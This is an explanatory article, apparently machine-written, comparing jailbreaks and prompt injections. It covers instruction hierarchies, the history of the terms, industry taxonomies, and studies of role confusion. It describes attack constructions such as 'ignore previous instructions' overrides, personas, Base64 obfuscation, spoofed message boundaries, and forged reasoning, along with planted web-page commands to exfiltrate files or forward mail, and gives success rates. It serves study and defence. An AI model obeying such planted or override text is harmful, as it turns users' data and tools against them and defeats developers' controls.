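# Techniques shared by jailbreaks and prompt injections

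## What a language model reads and how attackers use it

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are text-based attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A jailbreak attacks a model's safety training to try to get output that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, untrusted text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Neither requires access to the model's code or the computers it runs on. The attacker only needs to get the right text into the model's input, and the same kind of text often works for both attacks. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts injections by how attackers build them, and its catalogue includes several tricks that began in jailbreak research, such as invented personas.

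### Tokens, roles and the context window

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software around it picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this for each token of the reply. The sequence that the model reads before it answers is called the context window. The reply depends only on the context window and what the model learned in training, so a developer who wants the model to take something else into account has to add it to the context window as text.

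Damianakis and Psounis write the context of a typical application as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, which the developer places ahead of the conversation, u is the user's message, and d is data such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool output. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on. In a chat, earlier turns also stay in the context and affect the model's replies. Within days of ChatGPT's release, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that the chatbot seemed much harder to trick when the chat had opened with a plain request that it refused (*A new AI game*, 2022).

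The application puts a role tag on each message to mark whether the text comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, specified that the application always sets the role and the model never generates it. The document also allowed the user role to cover both what end users type and, as "a catch-all", other data the model was supposed to see, so text that no user had typed could arrive under the user's tag.

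The tags also indicate a ranking. OpenAI's documentation of its harmony format gives the order in which messages prevail when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output), tool. This kind of rule is called an instruction hierarchy. Models learn it in training, and it forbids text from a less trusted source to override text from a more trusted one. Damianakis and Psounis compared several vendors' documents and found a broadly similar order, with no authority for web pages, uploaded files, tool output or text that a user quotes. They caution that vendors differ on details and that no common standard exists. The tags are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and models do not follow the ranking reliably.

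### Safety training, guard classifiers and agents

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. The resulting model will plausibly continue almost any text, including text its developer would rather it didn't. Safety training then gives the model a strong tendency to refuse certain requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely.

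Early measurements give a rough idea of how much safety training adds. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) put 390 questions from 13 areas prohibited by OpenAI's usage policy to six models. They reported the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, which here meant getting a response that actually answered the question. With no jailbreak, the rate was 0.857 for Dolly, an open model without safety training, and 0.410 for the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because the two models differed in much besides safety training, and 0.410 looks high partly because the areas included legal opinions and political lobbying, on which the models answered freely. When the researchers added jailbreak prompts they had collected online, the average for GPT-3.5 rose to 0.685, and the most effective prompt reached 0.998. Newer models have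 long since replaced the ones tested, but the results show that a model can refuse a plain question and still answer it when other text surrounds it.

Developers therefore add a second layer outside the model, called a guard classifier. This separate model or filter inspects inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks like an attack or harmful content. It can stop a message before the main model reads it, or withhold a finished answer from the user, without changing the main model. *Jailbroken* (2023), a paper on why safety training fails, distinguishes this flagging and filtering from training that shapes the model itself.

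Many applications now also give the model tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or an email account. Willison describes AI agents as language model systems that use tools. An agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call as text, and the surrounding program carries it out and puts the result into the context window under a tool tag. The model then reads the longer sequence and either calls another tool or answers. This loop makes attacks more serious because it brings strangers' text into the context window and turns the model's output into actions. The vendor-confirmed exploits that Damianakis and Psounis list include one that took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click by the victim and another that let an attacker run code through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

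### The museum's assistant

Suppose a museum puts an assistant on its website, with a system prompt that tells the model to answer only questions about opening hours. An attacker wants the assistant to reply BANANA. The word is harmless, so the model's safety training doesn't prevent the reply. Only the museum's instruction does, and an attacker who gets the model to reply BANANA anyway has carried out a prompt injection. If the attacker instead got the model to fulfill a request that the developer trained it to refuse, the attack would be a jailbreak.

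Any such attack has three parts that can vary separately. The request is what the attacker wants the model to do, here to reply BANANA. The construction is how the attacker builds the text around that request. The delivery is the route the text takes to the model. Damianakis and Psounis divide attacks in much the same way, and also use the word "payload" for the part of the text that states the request.

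An attacker can deliver the text directly or indirectly. In a direct injection, the attacker types it into the museum's chat box. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it somewhere the assistant will read it, without ever using the assistant. For example, if the assistant looks up public holidays on the local tourist office's website, the attacker can plant the text on that page. When an innocent visitor later asks whether the museum opens on Monday, the assistant fetches the page, the planted text enters the context window along with the list of holidays, and the visitor reads BANANA.

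An attacker can change the construction while keeping the same request and route. He might tell the assistant to disregard the museum's rule. He might use role-play framing, proposing a game in which the assistant plays a character with a one-word vocabulary. He might use obfuscation, which changes the form of the text but keeps its meaning. For example, he could write the request in Base64, an encoding that represents data with 64 ordinary characters. Or he might use structural spoofing, formatting the text to look as if it came from the museum's own developers. He can try any of these in the chat box or on the tourist office's page, and with a different request. A jailbreak that seeks forbidden content can therefore have the same construction as an injection that tries to make the assistant say BANANA.

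Constructions matter to researchers because nobody can search the possible texts one by one. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 different texts of 50 tokens. They conjecture that the successful ones cluster around a fairly small number of strategies. In two public competitions whose entries they collected, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective.

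An attack also needs a rule for what counts as success. Formally, the attacker looks for the text that maximises Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where R is the model's reply, O is the attacker's objective and JUDGE is a test that returns true or false. The formula uses a probability because the software picks each token partly at random, so the same text can work on one try and fail on the next. The test is trivial for BANANA, but for a jailbreak someone has to decide whether the answer delivers what was requested. Studies use different criteria for this, so their success rates are rarely directly comparable.

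### Where the names came from

The term "prompt injection" is a little older than the blog post that made it famous. Preamble, an AI security company, reports in its company history, *5 Years of Defending AI*, that it disclosed the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and kept its methods private. Ten days later, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, were vulnerable to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term, four months before he used it himself.

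The name "prompt injection" spread in September 2022. On the 11th, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 had instructions to translate a text from English into French. The text told the model to disregard those instructions and print a short taunt, and the model printed it. Goodside then added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain tricks, but the model printed the taunt again. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's input directly into a database command, so a user who types part of a command can delete a table. Developers were building GPT-3 applications the same way, by joining their own instructions and the user's text into one string. Database developers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately. Willison hoped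 for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

His post also describes an early case outside the laboratory. A recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to print nonsense words and repeat its own instructions.

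That November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, gave separate names to the two things users had done to the bot. Goal hijacking makes the model print a phrase of the attacker's choice instead of doing its task, and prompt leaking makes it reveal the application's instructions. On 35 sample applications from OpenAI's website, their best attacks hijacked the goal in 58.6% of attempts and leaked the prompt in 23.6%. The strongest model tested was the easiest to hijack, while the rate for the weakest was 13.8%. This may well be because a model that follows instructions better also follows injected ones better, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The hijacking rate was 70.0% when the target phrase was harmless and 49.3% when it was violent. In the museum example, BANANA is therefore probably an easy request, and an attack that succeeds with it may not succeed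 as often with a more harmful one.

People already used "jailbreaking" to mean removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone. After ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, they began using it for language models too, and by 4 December it meant talking the chatbot out of its refusals. In a post that day, Willison called this "subtly different" from prompt injection, which he associated with applications that combine trusted and untrusted text.

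The best-known early jailbreak appeared the same month. It gave ChatGPT an alter ego, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, that was free of OpenAI's rules. The student who wrote it, posting on Reddit as walkerspider, said in *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) that he had spent about an hour and a half testing it. Dozens of other users wrote their own versions. Shen and colleagues later gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts dating up to December 2023 and grouped them by similarity of wording. The group around the original DAN was the earliest and most widespread. Prompts in the next most prominent group were longer, averaging 934 tokens against 426, and told the model to ignore all its previous instructions, as Goodside's text had. So within about a year of the first examples, people writing jailbreaks were borrowing from prompt injection.

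Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in February 2023, when nearly everyone still assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, they described how attackers could instead plant instructions in web pages that a search engine retrieves, emails that an assistant processes, code that a completion tool imports, and even text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat. One demonstration used the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing Chat could read the page that a user had open. Instructions on that page influenced the model even when the user could not see them.

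People have never fully agreed on how to use the two terms. Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Sander Schulhoff, who runs a large prompt-hacking competition, admitted in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) that he had long thought one was a subset of the other.

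## How jailbreaks and prompt injections differ

The two terms describe different features of an attack, so the same attack can be both. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, to get content the model would normally refuse to produce, and its target, the model's safety training. They define a prompt injection by its method, in which the attacker's text overrides trusted instructions because the model fails to separate them from untrusted input.

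### The formal definition

The definition of a prompt injection starts from the context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, which consists of the system prompt, user message and data. The data are divided into segments d₁, d₂ and so on, such as web pages or tool outputs. An injection is a transformation T(C, x) that embeds the attacker's text x in this context. It is direct if x is put into u and indirect if x is put into a segment dᵢ. The definition also requires that the attacker build x so that the model treats it as an instruction with high authority, and that the model's reply R break a rule in s or go against what the user originally wanted.

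The attacker chooses x to maximise Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True]. JUDGE returns true only if the reply achieves his objective O and violates the policy in force. In the museum example, s is the rule about opening hours, u is the visitor's question about Monday, and d₁ is the tourist office's page. If x is on that page and the assistant replies BANANA, the reply violates s and fails to answer u. If the museum had set up its assistant to name fruit on request, a visitor could get the same reply by asking for it, and there would be no injection.

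The definition of a jailbreak has no such condition on s or u. It requires only a model with safety training and a request that the training covers. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that an attack with no s or u to override is not an injection, however the attacker phrases it, and that jailbreaks and injections overlap but neither class contains the other.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections also involve different levels in one ranking of the sources that a model reads. The ranking puts the model maker's hard rules and safety training at the top, above the platform's system prompt. A jailbreak targets this top level. In an injection, text from a lower level overrides an instruction from a higher level that is still below the top.

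### Verdicts on seven cases

| Case | Jailbreak? | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sends a persona prompt to a model with no system prompt and asks for refused content | Yes | No |
| An attacker gets the museum's assistant to reply BANANA | No | Yes |
| A user extracts a confidential system prompt | No | Yes |
| A web page gets an agent to forward its user's mail | No | Yes |
| A web page gets an assistant to produce refused content | Yes | Yes |
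| A user pastes in a document without noticing its hidden instructions | Only if they ask for refused content | Yes |
| A user overrides a safety rule in the developer's system prompt | Only if the model would refuse without the rule | Yes |

In the persona case, s is empty and u is the attacker's own message, so there is no one else's instruction to override. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of the "grandma" exploit, in which the user asks for forbidden information in the form of a story like the ones his grandmother told. Adding a line about ignoring all previous instructions would not make this an injection, because there are no previous instructions. If the persona prompt asked a bare model only for BANANA, it would be neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection.

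BANANA breaks only the museum's rule. Damianakis and Psounis treat extracting a confidential system prompt the same way, along with getting a support bot to recommend a competitor or a translation tool to write code. But extraction does not always involve an injection. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that an adversary may instead find the system prompt in a configuration file. And if a vendor had trained its model never to reveal system prompts, getting it to reveal one would also be a jailbreak.

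The standard example of the mail case comes from a March 2024 post in Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025). He imagines a personal assistant that can search and send email. Its owner might ask it to find a flight number and forward it to his partner. A stranger might send an email asking it to forward the latest sales figures to the stranger's address. Both requests are ordinary uses of the same tools, and the second is an attack only because of its source. A request planted in a web page would work the same way.

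Developers now train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, so an attack that uses a page to make a model forward mail also overcomes some training. It still isn't a jailbreak in Damianakis and Psounis's sense, because forwarding mail is not content that the model refuses to produce. An attack is both a jailbreak and an injection if the page gets the model to comply with a request it would refuse from its own user.

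In May 2023, Willison described a website that came close to this combined case. It invited visitors to open Bing's sidebar in Microsoft's browser. Tiny text in the page's source, disguised with lookalike characters, told the assistant to return to "Sydney", a persona Microsoft had been trying to suppress, and to answer any message, however unethical. The attack worked. It was an unusual indirect injection because visitors had come to meet Sydney, so the page overrode Microsoft's instructions rather than the visitors' own. Whether it was also a jailbreak depends on whether Microsoft had suppressed the persona through training or only through instructions in the context.

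The pasted document is harder to classify. The attacker's text is inside u, so the injection is direct under the formal rule. But Damianakis and Psounis also describe the direct attacker as someone acting as the user, and here the user is the victim. Their ranking does make clear that text a user quotes has no authority. Greshake and colleagues counted copied and pasted text as an indirect route, which fits better because the text comes from a third party. Willison reports that Riley Goodside demonstrated a version with an image in 2023. The image looked like a blank white square, but it contained off-white lettering that instructed the model to say it didn't know what the text said and to mention a sale at a cosmetics shop, and GPT-4 did both.

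The last case causes the most confusion in practice. Willison notes that chat applications keep many of their safety rules in the system prompt. For example, when ChatGPT gained access to the image generator DALL-E 3, its system prompt contained many restrictions on what to draw. By contrast, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, resisted harmful requests even with no system prompt. Suppose the museum forbids its assistant to suggest headache remedies, and a visitor gets it to suggest one anyway. The model would have answered without the rule, so the visitor has overridden only the museum's instruction, which makes this an injection even though it looks like a jailbreak. Ordinary users usually can't tell whether a refusal comes from training or from the system prompt, so people who name an attack by what they see on the screen will often pick the wrong term.

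Both definitions also assume an attacker. In June 2024, Willison reported a case without one. A developer had built a demo chatbot that answered questions using the documentation for Willison's software. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The chatbot's search always returned the closest match, however poor, and had retrieved release notes that included an example prompt about pretending to be a gerbil. Willison called this an accidental indirect prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis's definition excludes it because nobody wrote the text as an attack, but the model made the same mistake of treating data as an instruction.

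### Rival usages

Willison made the best-known argument for keeping the terms apart in a 2024 post. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert safety filters that are part of the model itself, and prompt injection as an attack on applications that developers build on top of models. He says an attack is prompt injection only if the application concatenates trusted and untrusted text into one prompt.

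Concatenation alone does not distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections, because nearly every deployed chatbot joins a system prompt to the user's message. Suppose the system prompt only sets a friendly tone, and a user gets the chatbot to produce, in that tone, content it would normally refuse. Damianakis and Psounis's definition classifies this as a jailbreak only, because the user overrode none of the developer's instructions. This is consistent with Willison's account, which treats concatenation as necessary for an injection but not sufficient.

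Sander Schulhoff used to think of injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and of jailbreaking as the subset in which the bad thing violated a company's terms of service. He writes on Learn Prompting that he had found no agreed definitions when writing a paper on his prompt-hacking competition. Then Goodside posted an injection that used invisible text, and a user known as Pliny the Prompter questioned whether it was an injection. In the discussion on X, replies from Willison and Greshake persuaded Schulhoff to treat the terms as separate. The first version of his explanation on Learn Prompting is dated 4 February 2024, a month before Willison's post.

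In the December 2024 version, Schulhoff defines injection as overriding the developer's instructions with untrusted user input. He says a jailbreak involves no developer instructions. Taken literally, this would make it impossible to jailbreak any product with a system prompt, but his example of a jailbreak is a DAN prompt in ChatGPT, which has one. Elsewhere he says only that jailbreaking doesn't *necessarily* override instructions, which is easier to defend. His example of an injection is a user who gets a book-recommendation site to threaten the president. If the underlying model was trained to refuse threats, that attack is also a jailbreak.

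OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes a list of the ten main security risks in language model applications, uses a much broader definition. Its entry *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) defines the vulnerability as user prompts altering a model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways", whether or not a trusted instruction is present. As Real Python notes in its glossary, the entry classifies jailbreaking as the form of prompt injection in which the input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. By this definition, a persona prompt sent to a bare model is a prompt injection.

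OWASP published its next edition on 4 August 2026 and again ranked prompt injection first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The definition still seems broad. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026) paraphrases it as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The security company Invicti (2026) says the entry now also covers attacks across different media, injections that persist in a system's memory, and the damage an agent can do. The Japanese news aggregator TechFeed (2026) lists direct and indirect jailbreaks under the same entry.

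NIST, the American standards agency, divides attacks mainly by route in the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, NIST describes injection as either direct, when attackers enter commands that override trusted instructions, or indirect, when they manipulate outside sources that influence the model. The technology company Cisco says in its own summary that attackers can use "direct prompting attacks" to bypass a model's defences and produce harmful output, which describes a jailbreak. An earlier edition covered jailbreaking in its section on direct injection, which Willison called a misclassification in a short note on that edition, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Classifying by route is also difficult when a web page makes an assistant produce content it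 would otherwise refuse, because the attack has the goal of a jailbreak but arrives indirectly.

MITRE, an American non-profit, lists jailbreaks and prompt injections as separate techniques in the July 2026 edition of its ATLAS, although Pillar Security, a vendor, has written that ATLAS classifies jailbreaking as a form of injection. MITRE defines a jailbreak as getting a model to ignore or circumvent its safety behaviour and produce output that it should withhold. It defines an injection as a malicious prompt that causes the model to act in unintended ways, often by making it ignore its original instructions. Since November 2025, MITRE has listed triggered injections, which a user's action or some other event sets off, alongside direct and indirect ones.

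MITRE's categories still overlap, because its entry on direct injection lists generating harmful content as one possible purpose. But its entry on jailbreaks also includes a method that could not be an injection, because it requires no attacking prompt. Someone with full access to a model can change its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it no longer refuses.

### One category or two

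Pillar Security grants that there is some logic to putting jailbreaks and prompt injections in one category, since both work through crafted input and a single heading makes the taxonomy simpler. Overriding instructions, personas and Base64, which MITRE lists among common jailbreak strategies, also work in injections. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* adds that each attack can help the other succeed, though IBM still counts them as two distinct techniques. OWASP's single heading is probably good enough for a developer who only wants a checklist of ways that text can make a chatbot misbehave.

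The usual argument for separating jailbreaks from prompt injections is that they have different attackers and victims, but this doesn't hold for direct injections. In a typical jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something the model's developer has decided to withhold. In an indirect injection, the attacker is an outsider and the victim is the user, who may lose his mail. In a direct injection, the attacker is again the user. A visitor who gets the museum's chat box to output BANANA is working against a company's rules, just as a jailbreaker is.

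In all of these cases, the two attacks differ in the boundary they break. A jailbreak breaks a limit on what the model will produce even for someone entitled to give it instructions, while an injection breaks the separation between text that is entitled to instruct the model and text that isn't.

Willison also distinguished the two attacks by the harm they could do. In 2024 he thought the most common risk from jailbreaking was an embarrassing screenshot, and he knew of no real crime that a jailbreak had made possible. He considered injection far more serious because an attacker could use it to turn an application's private data and tools against its owner. This distinction has held up less well than his definitions. MITRE now lists generating malicious commands and invoking an agent's tools among the uses of a jailbreak, and an injection that only makes a model output "BANANA" harms nobody.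 Willison himself said that the damage from an injection depends on what the application can do.

Willison's point about remedies is stronger. A detection product trained on known jailbreaks might block the grandmother story but let through the email about sales figures, which contains nothing forbidden. He also complained that people who want fewer refusals dismiss protection against injection as censorship, when its purpose is to stop strangers from giving orders to someone else's assistant. Even OWASP separates the remedies. According to the Japanese translation of its entry, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)* (2025), developers can mitigate injections with safeguards in system prompts and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

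Treating jailbreaks and prompt injections as overlapping categories therefore describes the attacks better than treating jailbreaking as a subset of injection. OWASP can make it a subset only by defining injection so broadly that an attack needs no instruction to override, which removes the feature that explains why the mail attack works. Researchers can keep the categories separate and still study the shared techniques together. Damianakis and Psounis left benchmarks that consist only of harmful requests, with no system prompt or developer rules, out of their collection of injections. They kept personas and other constructions from jailbreak research that also appeared in injections, and sorted them into the same six classes as the rest.

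## Why both attacks arrive through the same channel

The same technique can work in both a jailbreak and a prompt injection because a language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens. People often say the two attacks use the same channel, which can mean three different things.

### Three meanings of "same channel"

In the broadest sense, the channel is the token stream itself. Every attack made of text uses it.

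In a narrower sense, the channel is the input box. Direct jailbreaks and direct prompt injections both arrive through it, but indirect attacks don't, so a filter that checks only what visitors type into the museum's chat box will miss text planted on the tourist office's page.

In the narrowest sense, the shared channel is a single message that is both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, such as a web page that gets an assistant to produce content it would otherwise refuse. Most attacks are only one or the other.

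The explanation for the shared techniques needs only the broadest sense. It goes like this:

1. The model reads a single sequence of tokens.
2. Role tags are part of that sequence, and they have force only because training taught the model to respond to them.
3. Other features of a text, such as its style and position, can outweigh the tags.
4. A construction that moves the model from one position in the sequence can therefore move it from another.

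Current chatbots and agents do read a single sequence, so the argument depends mostly on whether style and position really can outweigh the tags.

### What gives a role tag its force

A chat template is a set of formatting rules that turns a conversation into tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern templates mark the start and end of each message with special tokens that only the template can insert. The role's name comes right after the opening token. If a user or a web page supplies the characters of a special token, the software turns them into several ordinary tokens.

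A model could reliably tell who wrote a passage by looking back to the most recent special token and reading the role name after it. According to Edelman and colleagues, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, could do this with only two layers. But nothing forces a model to learn this method. In ordinary training conversations, each role has its own style, so a model that went by style instead would nearly always get the role right. The two methods give different answers only when someone writes text in the wrong style for its role, which is what an attacker does.

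Role tags began as a formatting trick. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell recount in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), an early model given the question "What is 1+1?" might have continued with another question. Users got answers by writing the prompt as a dialogue, with one label before the question and another before the reply. Developers later replaced these labels with tags that the software inserts, and over time they used the tags for more purposes, including marking which text to trust.

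Models learn to trust text according to its role in two ways, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026). Providers deliberately train them to prioritize more privileged roles. Ordinary training data reinforces this, because much of it consists of conversations in which the model obeys the system prompt. So an application that mistakenly tags a stranger's text with a more privileged role gives that text more influence.

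The tags have different effects in different models, so the software doesn't enforce them. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models on 1,080 scenarios with up to five conflicting instructions each. They varied only how the instructions reached the model and scored almost 1.9 million replies. In every model of Alibaba's Qwen family, a policy at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines, but in OpenAI's gpt-oss, the same kind of policy won most of them when the model acted at all.

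*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) found a similar spread among eight models when system and user instructions directly conflicted. Some models treated the system tag as a sign of authority, and others hardly responded to it. A third group followed an instruction less often when it had the system tag than when both instructions came through one channel. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of the conflicts.

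Labels can still have a large effect. One experiment in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) kept a passage and its system role the same and changed only the word in a tag around it. The model explicitly flagged an error in the passage in 30% of cases when the tag was a meaningless string, and in 70% when it was "memory". Much of the label's effect therefore came from its ordinary meaning, as one would expect if models learn about labels the way they learn about other words.

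### Testing whether style outweighs tags

Earlier researchers had moved instructions from one role to another and found that the output often stayed the same. This may be because the model loses track of who wrote the text, or because it keeps track but doesn't apply the ranking of roles. Ye and colleagues tried to find out which by measuring what a model represents internally as it processes text.

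For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers at every layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the token from a weighted sum of those numbers. To train a probe to predict a token's role, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary text from pretraining collections and made five copies of each, tagged as system text, user text, tool output, the model's answer, and the model's reasoning (the working notes that many newer models write before they answer). The five copies had identical wording, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could instead learn that questions usually come from users, without learning anything about tags.

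The probe gives each token t a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role CoTness, after "chain of thought", the usual name for the working notes:

CoTness(t) = P(CoT | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the list of numbers for the token, usually from a middle layer.

They first ran a short conversation about growing tomatoes through gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% on this measure, while the user's messages averaged 3% and the answers 5%. So the probe worked on real dialogue, although it had not been trained on any. Then they removed every tag, and the reasoning still scored 83%. Finally, they put the whole conversation under user tags, as if a user had typed all of it. The reasoning scored 85% again, and the probe gave it a 2% chance of being user text.

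The probe had learned from tags alone, yet it responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as more or less the same feature, and that style outweighs the tags when the two conflict.

One conversation about tomatoes is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models, putting users' messages under the tool tag. This is roughly what happens when an agent reads a planted command. The average probability of the user role stayed between 76% and 88%, and the tool role never reached 20%. In gpt-oss-20b, the user role's average probability fell from 99.7% under the correct tag to 87.6% under the tool tag, a small drop for something that is supposed to separate instructions from data.

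The probability of the system role also fell steadily as tokens got further from the start of the context, and adding system tags later did not bring it back up. This may explain why long system prompts lose authority towards the end.

### One forgery in two attacks

The probes measure internal states, so Ye and colleagues also needed to show that these states affect behaviour. They had another language model write text that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that the request was acceptable. They delivered this forged reasoning by two routes.

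The chat test added forged reasoning to a user message containing one of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark. In the agent test, the model had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. This test used 100 pages, once with the command alone and once with forged reasoning beside it.

| Test | Success without forged reasoning | Success with forged reasoning |
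|---|---|---|
| Chat, gpt-oss models and o4-mini | 0–4% | Above 80% |
| Chat, GPT-5 family | 0–4% | 17–52% |
| Agent reading a web page | 0–2%, but 26% on gpt-oss-20b | 56–70% |

The chat test was a jailbreak and the agent test was an injection by Damianakis and Psounis's definitions. Ye and colleagues call both of them prompt injections, because in both cases the text imitates a more trusted role. The same construction worked through the user's message and through tool output, which is good evidence for the last step of the single-stream argument. No single message did both jobs, however, since the requests were different and each text had only one purpose.

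It seems fairly clear that forged reasoning works mostly because of its style, rather than because its arguments persuade the models. Ye and colleagues replaced the justifications with absurd ones, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, and these succeeded 60% of the time on average, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When they kept the argument but rewrote it in ordinary prose, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, whereas a persuasive argument should survive a change of wording. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing a single two-word phrase typical of the model's reasoning lowered the success rate to 42%.

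The probe scores also predicted which attacks would succeed. Among 626 chat attempts, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% of the time in the group with the highest. Half of these attempts were the rewritten versions, so this result partly repeats the previous one. In the more informative agent version, Ye and colleagues put the same command into 212 frames, some of which stated who had written it, and sampled 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command's user score increased. A higher score predicted more success even among frames that all attributed the command to the user.

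Most models resisted plain planted commands almost completely. This is surprising, because text that sounds like a user's scores as user text even under a tool tag, so such commands should often work. Ye and colleagues argue that the models have memorised common attacks, such as requests to upload secrets, and refuse them without working out where they came from. That is plausible, and it fits with how badly the same models did against an unfamiliar attack. But it means that role confusion is not always enough for an attack to succeed.

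The study also covers a limited set of models. The main tests used only OpenAI models, up to the GPT-5 family. An appendix adds chat results for GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi-K2-Instruct (84%) and MiniMax-M2 (74%). Ye and colleagues did not try the forgery on any Claude or Gemini model or on later OpenAI models such as GPT-5.4. They expect further training to teach models to spot it. They ran the probes only on open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reused the method on one Qwen and one Gemma model in an exploratory test and found moderate predictive power, with scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

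### Imitation tags and newer models

Models can treat planted text as a user message even if nobody outside the application can insert the chat template's special tokens. Edelman and colleagues tested this on newer models with a kind of structural spoofing, in which the planted text imitates both the look of a message boundary and the content of a user's request. The software correctly breaks the imitation into ordinary tokens, but models often respond as if a real user message had begun.

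To measure impersonation separately from the model's willingness to do harm, researchers compared how often a model carried out a malicious task when the user requested it and when the task arrived in a tool's output. On office tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents, GPT-5.4 complied with the user 49.8% of the time and with the planted text 47.8% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 28.6% and 29.7%, so the planted text worked about as well as a user request. The most resistant of the six models, Claude Opus 4.8, complied with the planted text 63% as often as with the user. In a simpler test with harmless tasks, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

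These figures are probably higher than an attacker would get in practice, because Edelman and colleagues let the planted text contain any characters, and some real tools remove or alter the ones the attack relies on. But the results show that filtering out special tokens is not enough.

In other experiments, Edelman and colleagues correct Ye and colleagues on one point. Style is an important cue, but it isn't the only one, and models differ in how much they rely on it. Edelman and colleagues gave models conversations with misleading cues and asked whether a particular snippet came from a tool. Some conversations had misleading content with no fake boundaries, and others had fake boundaries around random web text, which gave no hint of its author. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake boundaries did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content.

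Even the choice of language can serve as a cue. Twelve of the 13 models in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) followed the higher-ranking instruction more often when it and the conflicting instruction were in different languages. The average gain was only three percentage points, but a model that relied only on the tags would show no gain.

Since there are several cues, training a model to ignore one may leave it relying on another. Edelman and colleagues saw this happen in a tiny transformer trained from scratch. After training on normal conversations, it judged roles by content. After further training against misleading content, it resisted that attack but became vulnerable to fake boundaries. They then fine-tuned a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, against each attack separately. Training on fake boundaries gave no protection against misleading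 content. Training on misleading content helped slightly against a few kinds of fake boundary, but not against imitations of Qwen's own format.

### Training models to rank their sources

The main attempt to strengthen role tags is instruction-hierarchy training. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2024, before the hierarchy had a separate developer role. They trained models to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with higher-ranking ones and ignore those that conflicted.

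Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI's more recent version, define the rule precisely. Let Cᵢ be the set of replies that the instructions of role i allow, and let Bᵢ₋₁ be the set of replies that all the more trusted roles have left open. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

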